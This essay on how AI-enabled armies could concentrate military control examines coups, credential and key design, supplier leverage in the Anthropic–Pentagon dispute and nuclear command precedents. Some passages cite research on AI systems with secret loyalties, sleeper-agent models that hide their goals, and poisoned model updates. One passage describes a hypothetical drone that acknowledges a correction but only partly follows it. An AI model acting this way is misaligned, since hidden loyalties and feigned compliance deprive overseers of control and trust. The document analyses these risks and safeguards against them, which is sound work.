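# Senior officers as gatekeepers of AI-enabled forces, and the risk of a military veto

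## Why automation could leave a few people in control of an army

Every ruler, whether an elected president or a dictator, depends on other people to use armed force. The ruler gives an order, officers turn it into plans, and soldiers carry them out. This dependence limits rulers, because soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and also endangers them, because soldiers can turn their weapons on the government. Military AI may change both the limit and the danger. If autonomous systems take over the work of soldiers and junior officers, the number of people who must agree before a ruler can use force may shrink from many thousands to a handful.

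A gatekeeper here is a person who must consent or act before anyone can use a military force. In an automated army, senior officers are the obvious candidates, though engineers, ministers or company executives could also be gatekeepers. No country has yet had such an army, so this section begins with the human army it would replace.

### Orders and the people who pass them on

In an army, a squad of about nine soldiers belongs to a platoon, the platoon to a company, the company to a battalion, and so on up through brigades and divisions to a commander who answers to the ruler. In the United States, the chain of command has roughly ten people between the president and the leader of an infantry squad.

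An order is broken into more specific instructions as it passes down the chain of command. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) gives the example of an order to take and hold an island. At the bottom, this becomes many small instructions, such as to steer a ship to certain coordinates, ready the landing craft or fire on a particular target. At each level, somebody works out what the order from above requires of the people below. The ruler controls the army only to the extent that they do this faithfully.

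Torges describes a narrow margin of independent judgment that soldiers keep when following orders. They may question an order that does not fit what their unit sees on the ground, slow-walk a reckless one, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful", the legal term for an order that any ordinary soldier would recognise as criminal, such as one to shoot prisoners. The margin has to be narrow because an army whose members each decide for themselves cannot fight. The milder forms probably restrain a ruler more than open refusal does. An officer who asks for the order in writing, or wants a lawyer's opinion first, delays the ruler and gives a court, a legislature or another commander time to act.

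A well-known case of judgment low in the chain of command occurred in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was monitoring a new early-warning system and it signalled an American missile attack. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Petrov distrusted the system and did not report the alert upward. One person on duty thus stopped a false alarm from going further. The case is only partly comparable, because Petrov was doubting a machine rather than defying an order.

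A criminal order is more likely to be stopped if it has to pass through more people. As a hypothetical example, suppose each person in the chain of command has a 10 percent chance of refusing such an order, and each decides alone. The order would reach the squad about 35 percent of the time if it passed through ten people (0.9^10), and 81 percent of the time if it passed through only two. Real soldiers watch one another, so ten officers who share the general's politics are a weaker safeguard than this calculation suggests, though a single open refusal can embolden the rest.

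The effect of refusing an order depends on the rank of those who refuse as well as their number. A squad leader who refuses keeps nine soldiers out of action, and the company commander can send another squad. A theatre commander who refuses may hold up a whole campaign. Both are using the power to block, which is the ability to keep a force out of action by withholding consent. This differs from the power to commit, which is the ability to send a force into action. In a human army, a great many people have some power to block, but few of them could stop much by themselves.

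### Two kinds of coup

The same spread of power affects how governments fall. A military coup is an illegal seizure of government by members of the armed forces. In Chile on 11 September 1973, the armed forces attacked the presidential palace with tanks and jets, and the elected president, Salvador Allende, died there. A junta under the army's commander, Augusto Pinochet, took over the state. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a ruler already in office illegally removes the checks on their own power. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did this on 5 April 1992, two years after winning an election, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution.

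Pinochet and Fujimori both needed soldiers. Pinochet needed enough of them to overpower the government and deter any units that might have defended it. Fujimori already held the title of commander, but he needed troops in the streets to close parliament against its members' will, and the heads of the armed forces supplied them. Either plan could have failed if enough officers and soldiers had not taken part. An army made of people is therefore an obstacle to any president or general, who must persuade, deceive or frighten many others to seize power.

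### What happens when machines replace the people

Torges calls the positions in the chain "nodes" and asks how much of that obstacle remains as obedient systems take them over.

Automation begins with the people who use force directly. In the "loyal wingman" model, which the US Air Force is pursuing under the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones. The drones take the place of human pilots, any of whom could have questioned an order or hung back. One level up, a lead node such as a drone mothership can take a broad objective, like suppressing the air defences in a sector, and break it down into manoeuvres and attacks for a whole swarm. Officers used to do that work. The human now gives tasks to the lead node and does not deal with the individual drones.

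In principle, automation could extend to more than one layer of command. Higher systems could coordinate the swarms, and others could coordinate those systems, until a single human controlled a network that carried out orders at great speed. No one further down could then resist or delay a corrupt order. Torges thinks the danger could arise before this extreme, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. By default, that number falls with every human who leaves the chain of command.

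The share of an army needed to carry out a coup may be quite small. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A mostly human army with one robotic division near the capital might already be exposed.

According to Torges, three sorts of actor could exploit this concentration of control: a foreign adversary who hacks a powerful node, an insider who turns the network against the state, or the AI systems themselves if their goals are wrong. The struggle between rulers and officers concerns the insiders. Control can become concentrated without anyone planning it, because armed forces want more capability for less money, machines do not tire, and once an adversary automates, matching it can look like the only choice.

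The argument's weakest assumption is that the machines would always obey. Torges supposes that they would be perfectly loyal and lack a soldier's room for judgment, but engineers could train them to reject plainly illegal orders. Torges even lists refusals on narrow legal grounds among the safeguards worth borrowing from nuclear command. Davidson and colleagues also do not expect slavish loyalty by default, because military systems will attract scrutiny and pressure to make them follow the law. They worry that this pressure might not hold in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers in a hurry as tension with a rival mounts, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. If that is right,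 much depends on who sets that priority and who can change it later.

A second gap is that Torges's network includes only the nodes that give and receive orders. An automated force would presumably still need people to repair it, supply it and update its software, and some of them could stop it or take it over despite being outside the chain of command. Automation might therefore shift the gatekeeping role to different people as well as reduce the number of gatekeepers.

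Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, in the military and other institutions, from AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The first is singular loyalty, since an institution's leaders could replace a workforce whose allegiance they have to earn with AI systems loyal to one person or a small group. The second is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve the law while it advances somebody's hidden agenda. The chief executive of an AI company might have its AI workforce build such a loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations, including those that the armed forces use. The third is exclusive access, where a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan a takeover or break into an army's existing robots.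 Exclusive access also makes the other two risks worse, since a plotter with the best AI is better able to plant a loyalty that no one else can detect.

All three presuppose AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025, when the paper appeared, and the first two also require governments or armies to put such systems into key positions. The paper lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as likely culprits. AI systems with singular loyalty to a president could enable an executive coup, and the same technology could enable a military coup if it were loyal to a general instead. Secret loyalty creates a further difficulty for any scheme that relies on trustworthy officers, because the machines may obey someone other than the officer who holds the codes.

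### How far automation has gone

By late 2026 armies were using automation both at headquarters and at the front. The evidence below is American, partly because the United States publishes the kinds of budgets and directives that many other large militaries do not release.

At headquarters, the main change is decision support. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* defines these systems as tools that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers at any level of the chain of command. Their largest known use was in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The tempo was more than double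 that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Project Maven has since reported a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day.

People still approved these strikes, at least formally. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as changing how military staffs work rather than replacing human decisions outright, which seems a fair account of the current situation. But a thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds around the clock. A large staff could divide that work and still have time to think, but a few people could not, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls approval at such a rate rubber-stamping. Much of the judgment that Torges has in mind can therefore be lost even if everyone in the chain of command formally keeps their role.

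The defence department says its Drone Dominance programme delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the Iran campaign, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). Self-coordinating swarms are a further step, and a guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez said the dramatic change there was in command and control more than in the aircraft. A swarm can attack from several directions at once and react faster than a hierarchy of squads, platoons and companies can confer.

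Funding for drone forces has grown faster than the forces themselves. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) recounts that Replicator fell behind and that the department dissolved it into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in late 2025. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for up to $54.6 billion, an increase that DefenseScoop (2026) put at more than 24,000 percent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described it as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. The increase is so large partly because the request combines spending from across the department. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of it covers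 all unmanned efforts, from procurement to training and upkeep.

Congress has not agreed to anything on that scale. The bill that Senate appropriators unveiled in November 2026 provides $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* spreads these funds across the military services. The administration had hoped to fund part of its defence plans through a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

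A change in organisation may affect who holds control more than the budget does. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created, by memo, a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is to have "service-like authorities" and to combine procurement with operations, with a target date of 1 October 2027. It would be a functional combatant command, which is responsible for a kind of warfare worldwide rather than for a region.

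One officer would then have a large say over both the purchase and the use of autonomous forces, which looks like a step along Torges's path. It is hard to tell how large a step, because Hegseth also promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, and he did not say in the speech who would hold the credentials that make the machines accept an order. The command also does not exist yet. It needs legislation, and its start-up money depends on the reconciliation bill, whose passage is doubtful, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*. Most recently, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that a memo from the interim team, Project Agincourt, sets near-term deadlines for firming up the plan.

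The written American rule on autonomous weapons is weaker than the standard reassurance, repeated in Breaking Defense's opinion piece *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), that no machine can use lethal force unless a human approves. The Defense Department issued the rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive classifies weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. According to the Pentagon's summary, designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not specify how many people must exercise the judgment, or at what rank, so one general deciding for ten thousand drones might satisfy it.

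According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has approved a framework that would require AI and autonomous weapons systems to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, and keep records of how they selected targets. Such rules would give somebody the power to halt a force that is already active.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as the Office of Senator Gallego quotes it. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. The 90 days ran out in early September, but it is unclear whether a revised directive has come into force. Just Security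 notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A revised directive could therefore take a human out of the chain for those weapons with no change to the hardware.

### Two claims about the officers who remain

In Torges's limiting case, one human remains at the top. If that human is the ruler, no officer is left to refuse an order or lead a revolt. Senior officers are in the strongest position somewhere short of that limit, when machines have replaced most of the soldiers but the ruler must still go through a few commanders who hold the keys, which are the secrets or credentials the systems require to accept an order as valid.

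One claim about officers in that position is that they are a stronger check on a ruler than any general today. If one of them refuses an order, a large part of the force stays out of action, and the ruler has no colonels left to turn to instead. The opposing claim is that the same control makes the military more likely to seize power, because a general who wants to overthrow the government no longer has to win over thousands of soldiers who might refuse.

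## How keys, codes and software control an automated force

Both claims depend on the remaining officers controlling the machines, and rank alone would not give them that control. A sergeant recognises a general by face, uniform and reputation, whereas a drone's software compares a message with stored data, and the result determines whether the drone acts. Control of an automated force therefore belongs to whoever can send messages that pass the checks and, in the longer run, to whoever can change the checks.

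Suppose a general orders 500 armed drones to close a port. The software has to check that the order is genuine and that this general may give it. Somebody has to unlock the weapons and set the area and hours in which the drones may fire. Somebody may want to stop the drones partway through the operation. Months earlier, other people wrote the drones' software and issued the general's credential. A different person could control each of these steps, which would divide the powers to commit the drones, block their use and halt them.

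Armed forces do not publish the full design of their command software, so the table marks which layers are based on public evidence about real systems and which are inferred from ordinary computer security. The lists of possible holders are all inferred.

| Layer | Who could hold it | Power it gives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that an order is genuine | The general or ruler with the signing key; the technician who runs the signing system | Commit; block, by not signing | Routine on civilian and defence networks; inferred for armed swarms |
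| Deciding who may give which order | Ruler or minister on paper; an administrator in practice | Commit and block, by adding or removing names | Routine on computer networks; inferred for armed swarms |
| Unlocking weapons | Ruler, general, unit commander or ground crew | Block | Real for nuclear weapons and for hand-armed bombs; coded locks on drones are inferred |
| Limiting where and how long weapons may act | General or unit commander; the supplier, if the limit is hard-coded | Block outside the limits; halt when time runs out | American policy requires such limits |
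| Halting | Ruler, general, unit commander or safety officer | Halt | Real for rockets and single drones; a switch for a whole army is inferred |
| Updating software | The supplier writes, military testers approve, technicians install | All three | Court records describe it for one AI model; inferred for weapons |
| Issuing and revoking credentials | An administrator under a general, minister or ruler | All three, indirectly | Routine on civilian and defence networks; inferred for armed swarms |

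### From the order to the shot

A digital signature uses two linked numbers. The general keeps one, the private key, on a card or in a sealed device, and the drones store the other, the public key. The general's device combines the private key with the text of the order to produce the signature, and a drone uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If anyone changes a single coordinate, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so an enemy who captures a drone can check the general's orders but not forge them. Each order also needs a serial number and an expiry time. Without them, a disloyal colonel could record a valid order to fire and send it again a week later.

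A valid signature shows that somebody used the general's key, but not whether that person was the general or whether the general was acting under threat.

A general's signature on an order does not ensure that the drones will do what the general meant. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology that directs drone swarms on a commander's orders. In one successful entry, an OpenAI model would translate spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) uses the term "interpretive divergence" for a failure that can occur at this step, in which an enemy plants false sensor data to change how an AI system interprets an authentic order. The general could sign the translated instructions instead of the spoken ones, but a general who cannot read them would have to trust that the translation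 is accurate.

Permissions determine what a valid signature can authorize. They are usually a table of roles, which might let a colonel send drones to watch a port but not to fire on it. A minister may set the policy, but a technician enters it into the table, and the software enforces whatever the technician entered. If the table gives one general authority over a force of 500 drones, that general can commit them alone. If it also requires the minister's signature, either of them can block the drones' use, but neither can commit them alone.

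Locks on weapons allow a force to move without being able to fire. Nuclear weapons have coded locks. On conventional aircraft, ground crews pull safety pins from bombs and missiles before take-off, which gives some quite junior people a small power to block their use. Coded locks on drones could replace those crews with one officer who can release or withhold the whole force's weapons at once.

American policy is most explicit about limits on place and time. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. These limits change with every order. A developer could also hard-code a limit, such as a ban on firing inside the country's own borders, which would then apply whatever a general ordered until somebody changed the software.

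Sahoo proposes a limit based on consequences instead of geography. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it would be to undo. When the total reaches a budget the commander has set, the machine pauses until a human authorizes it again. In Sahoo's hypothetical example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 points each and 25 points together, so the swarm must pause when its drones have used an average of about three points each. This could stop a machine from drifting into actions its commander never wanted, but it would do little to restrain a commander whose own aims are wrong, because the commander sets the budget.

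### Off-switches and updates

Designers can easily give an officer the power to halt an automated force without the power to send it into action. At American rocket ranges, a safety officer can destroy a rocket that strays off course but cannot order a launch. With weapons, however, the enemy will also look for a way to trigger the halt. Anyone who learns a halt signal that needs no credential can stop the force. Requiring a credential guards against this, but gives control of the signal to whoever issues the credentials.

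Designers can build an off-switch into hardware, such as a circuit that cuts power to the weapon unless it keeps receiving a valid signal. Neither the weapon's AI nor a later software update could then remove the switch. But if an enemy found a way to trigger it, the flaw would be hard to fix. If no switch works, the only way left to stop a machine is to destroy it. In September 2009 American operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and the air force sent a crewed fighter to shoot it down before it left Afghan airspace.

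A switch inside the AI's own software is less dependable. In Sahoo's scenario, the commander tells the swarm to disregard a false target, and one drone acknowledges the instruction but shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target. Sahoo calls this "correction absorption" and proposes enforcing restrictions outside the part of the system that makes plans.

Software updates can change every check described so far. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and about 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, installed it. The update carried the company's valid signature. A signature on software has the same limit as one on an order, because it shows where the code came from but not what it will do. The best protection is probably to have the supplier write each update, military testers approve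 it and technicians install it, with each group able to block it. If one general can push an update through alone, that general can remove the other safeguards.

### Why the administrator can outrank the general

In effect, the drones store nothing about the general except an entry that links a public key to a role. An administrator creates that entry and can delete it. In a large system the administrator does this by signing certificates, which are short files stating that a public key belongs to the holder of a role, such as the commander of the port blockade. Every machine carries the public half of the administrator's own key, the root key, and accepts any certificate whose signature it can verify with that key.

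The general's credential therefore depends on the administrator's, but not the reverse. An administrator can make the general's card useless by revoking its certificate. The administrator can also gain the general's power to commit, without stealing anything, by issuing a second certificate for the same role to an accomplice.

An attack of this kind happened on the civilian internet in 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created more than 500 false ones. Somebody used one of them, for Google, to spy on the email of people in Iran. Their browsers accepted the certificate as genuine, so the attack did not require stealing Google's keys. The browser makers then removed DigiNotar's root key from their software, and the company soon went bankrupt. Whoever decides which root keys the machines carry therefore has power even over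 the administrator. In an automated army, that could be the supplier that builds the machines.

A general could order the administrator to restore the certificate or have the administrator arrested. But an arrest requires people willing to carry it out, and an automated army may have few of them near the server room.

The number of generals who hold keys is a poor guide to who can stop whom. If the ruler's own office runs the root certificate authority, it can reassign a refusing general's role within minutes, ending that general's power to block orders. If the general staff runs it, the system accepts the ruler's orders only as long as the officers leave the ruler's certificate in place.

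### What a machine does when the link fails

Revocation works only if it reaches the machines, and enemies jam radio links. A drone that has lost contact cannot receive a new order, a halt or a revocation, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will do. It can carry on under a standing permission given before launch, or it can stop by default, which may mean landing, flying home or holding fire.

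Governments have set rules before on what a weapon may do when contact or control is lost. A Hague Convention of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 likewise barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets by themselves after losing communications. There is now pressure to authorise weapons in advance to keep attacking without contact. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon is investing heavily in unmanned systems that can continue to strike targets after losing touch with their operators. This need not conflict with the 2012 rule, since a human could have chosen the targets before launch, but nobody could call off the strike once contact was lost.

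If drones have standing permission to keep operating when they lose their link to the capital, the unit commander who launches them gains power, because the capital cannot halt them while the link is down. A plotter could launch them under a valid order and then cut the link. If the drones stop by default when they lose the link, the capital gains power, because it can idle the force by withholding its signal. But anyone else who can break the connection can also halt the force, including an enemy with a jammer, a signals officer or the company that runs the satellites. Plotters could use this default to halt the units that would have defended the government.

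One compromise is a permission that expires. If the drones need a fresh signed permission every six hours, a general who turns against the government can use them for at most six hours after the centre stops signing. Sahoo suggests a different compromise, in which a machine that misses a check-in may take only reversible actions, such as watching the port, until contact returns. A force under heavy jamming probably couldn't keep up the scenario's 15-minute check-ins.

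### Requiring more than one key-holder

Any of these keys could have several holders. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n holders can together authorize an order. Any n−k+1 of them can block it, because that leaves only k−1 who might agree. With a 2-of-3 rule, any two holders can authorize an order, and any two can block it. With a 3-of-3 rule, any one holder can block it.

One way to build such a rule is to split a secret. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to rebuild it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it. For k = 2, the method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. The person who sets up the scheme, the dealer, chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder one point on the line.

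A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, so that 13 becomes 2. Let the secret unlock code be 7. The dealer picks a slope at random, say 3, and computes 7 + 3x modulo 11 for three people:

- The general gets x = 1, which gives 10.
- The minister gets x = 2, which gives 13, or 2.
- The ruler gets x = 3, which gives 16, or 5.

The general and the ruler now combine their shares. The value goes from 10 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3. That change of −5 equals 6 modulo 11, and it is spread over two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from the general's point gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The general alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10. A secret of 0 would fit a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would fit a slope of 9, and so on. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven possible secrets are equally likely.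 Real systems use primes with dozens of digits, and for k = 3 they use a parabola instead of a line.

The scheme has two weak points in a military setting. The dealer knows the whole secret, and so has much the same advantage as the administrator. And once two holders have rebuilt the secret, anyone who saw it can use it again without asking either of them. Shamir's paper gives the example of a company whose cheques need the approval of three executives. A device reads any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and then destroys its copy of the key. This prevents reuse only if the device really does destroy the copy.

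The other way is to require several signatures. Each holder has a separate private key that never leaves its card, and the drones check that k different holders have signed the same order. There is no shared secret to reassemble or protect. Each approval covers one order with one serial number and expiry time, so signatures for closing the port on Tuesday cannot authorize an attack on parliament on Wednesday. The signatures also record who agreed. This is clearly the better design for authorizing the use of force, but the requirement for k signatures is a rule in the drones' software, and whoever controls updates could delete it. A split secret avoids this problem because changing the software cannot produce a code that nobody has assembled. Newer threshold signatures combine some advantages of both designs. The holders use their shares to jointly produce a single valid signature, and the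 full key never exists in one place.

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, needs at least three of seven appointed officers to take part before it can use the root key that secures the top of that system. An army could protect the key that issues its officers' credentials the same way, but whether any army does so for autonomous weapons is not public.

### Suppliers as rival gatekeepers

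Companies outside the chain of command can control some of these layers and use them to block an operation. In 2022, by Elon Musk's own account, SpaceX declined a Ukrainian request to switch on its Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack with sea drones.

The AI developer Anthropic had much less technical control in its dispute with the Pentagon, which is unusually well documented because it went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told the company in autumn 2025 to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei,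 argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department, and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out of up to six months for some. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

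The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was largely about who sets the limits on military use of AI. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The government argues on democratic grounds that an elected commander-in-chief, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the department move to another vendor. The government's argument would also apply to a general who blocked lawful orders, but it doesn't support a ruler whose orders are unlawful.

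Anthropic held nothing like an authorization key. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Anthropic also could not see what users asked the model and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy. The closest thing to a gatekeeper's role appears in a statement by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders wanted the department to call them in real time for any exception to a red line. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions.

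The government's argument changed during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions, and the government's lawyers then argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" one. Suppliers shape what a model will refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's requests, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. However, each new Claude model replaces the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it before approving it for use. It is uncertain how much protection these tests give. Davidson and colleagues point out in the Forethought paper on coups that researchers have already built demonstration "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until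 they can act on them.

The courts disagreed about how far this fear could justify the government's actions. On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that any maker of a black-box model poses the same technical risk. The designation also rested on a second law, which a different court had to consider. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under that law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform functions the department considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

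The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its own work, although Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Based on the court's record since 2018, Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it will probably agree to do so.

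Anthropic's refusal achieved little beyond a delay. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* describes how Claude had reached officials with access to classified systems through Amazon's secret cloud and Palantir's software. Palantir had also built parts of its Maven targeting platform with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Engineers had to remove each connection separately, and any replacement needed its own security approval, Scientific American notes. Even so, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. That is about seven months after the deadline.

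A company that built drones might be much harder to replace than the supplier of Claude, which summarises information but doesn't fire weapons. The drone maker could control the updates, the spare parts and the root keys in the hardware. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has access to the data it needs to monitor the proprietary systems it already buys. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several independent providers. That would weaken any one company's power to block military operations, but it would also increase the number of organisations whose staff could plant a hidden flaw.

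## What nuclear command shows about officers who hold the keys

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for an automated army, because a few governments already control overwhelming force through codes and a small number of officers. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, count nine states that have built the bomb, and in four of them a severe political crisis affected the security or control of the weapons. Those crises give some idea of how much officers gained from having custody of the weapons.

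### Always and never

Rulers want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order, even if an enemy has just destroyed the capital, and never to work without it, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Dispersing the weapons, keeping them on the move and authorising commanders in advance to use them help with "always", while keeping them in a few guarded places and withholding the codes help with "never".

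Suppose an officer has a 1 percent chance of failing to carry out a genuine order and a 1 percent chance of firing without one. If either of two such officers can fire alone, a genuine order fails 0.01 percent of the time, but the chance of unauthorised use almost doubles, to 1.99 percent. If both must agree, the two risks swap values. A third officer and a 2-of-3 rule would make both risks about 0.03 percent, but only if the officers err independently and somebody can reach them in the minutes before enemy missiles land.

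Feaver also distinguished two ways of dividing control between civilians and the military. Under assertive control, officers cannot fire without something civilians hold, such as the codes. Under delegative control, officers have everything they need to fire, and only discipline and orders restrain them. American nuclear control in the 1950s was quite delegative. NORAD, which defended North American airspace, could fire nuclear weapons in combat without the president's specific approval. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, could retaliate on its own if an attack was under way and nobody could reach the president.

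Vipin Narang, another political scientist, thinks the two labels have held back the study of newer nuclear powers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argues that control falls on a spectrum, that a state's position on it shifts over time, and that every state at some point hands over the ability to use the weapons, whether or not it hands over the authority. A state might keep its codes in the capital in peacetime and release them to commanders early in a crisis. If an automated army worked the same way, a general who wanted the keys would have a reason to exaggerate a foreign threat.

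### What coded locks and the two-person rule prevent

In 1960 a congressional committee found that one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was all that protected American nuclear weapons in Europe from theft or misuse. Two years later President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons there. These locks, called permissive action links, are built into the weapon and keep it from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

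A permissive action link protects against anyone who has the weapon but not the code, whether a thief, an allied air force with American bombs on its planes, or an American colonel. It cannot stop the person who controls the codes from ordering the weapon's use. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, in a chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, add that even the best of these locks only delays someone who has the weapon and enough time to work on it.

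The locks also depend on the people who run them. Until 1977, Strategic Air Command reportedly used launch procedures for its long-range missiles that bypassed the normal codes. If so, officers whose main duty was to ensure the missiles would launch when ordered had quietly weakened a safeguard against unauthorized launch. Civilians who want assertive control over drones would therefore have to check the actual settings from time to time.

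The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon or carries out a launch. In an American missile launch centre, the switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all. In the terms used earlier, this is a 2-of-2 rule, so either officer can stop the pair from launching. The two-person rule prevents a launch or theft by one disturbed or disloyal person. It does not help if the two conspire, or if both obey a genuine but criminal order. It also does not suit every weapon, since most of the American interceptors that carried nuclear weapons in the 1950s had a single seat.

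### Who can launch, and who can stop a launch

An American nuclear launch would begin with an emergency conference among the president, the defense secretary and senior officers. If the president decides to strike, an officer in the Pentagon's war room reads out a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a personal card. A correct answer confirms that the order comes from the president. The war room then sends the launch crews a short coded message, which they compare with codes in their own safes.

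Officers in the nuclear launch process check who is giving the order but have no formal say in whether it is wise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and military advisers must transmit and implement the order. Nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017).

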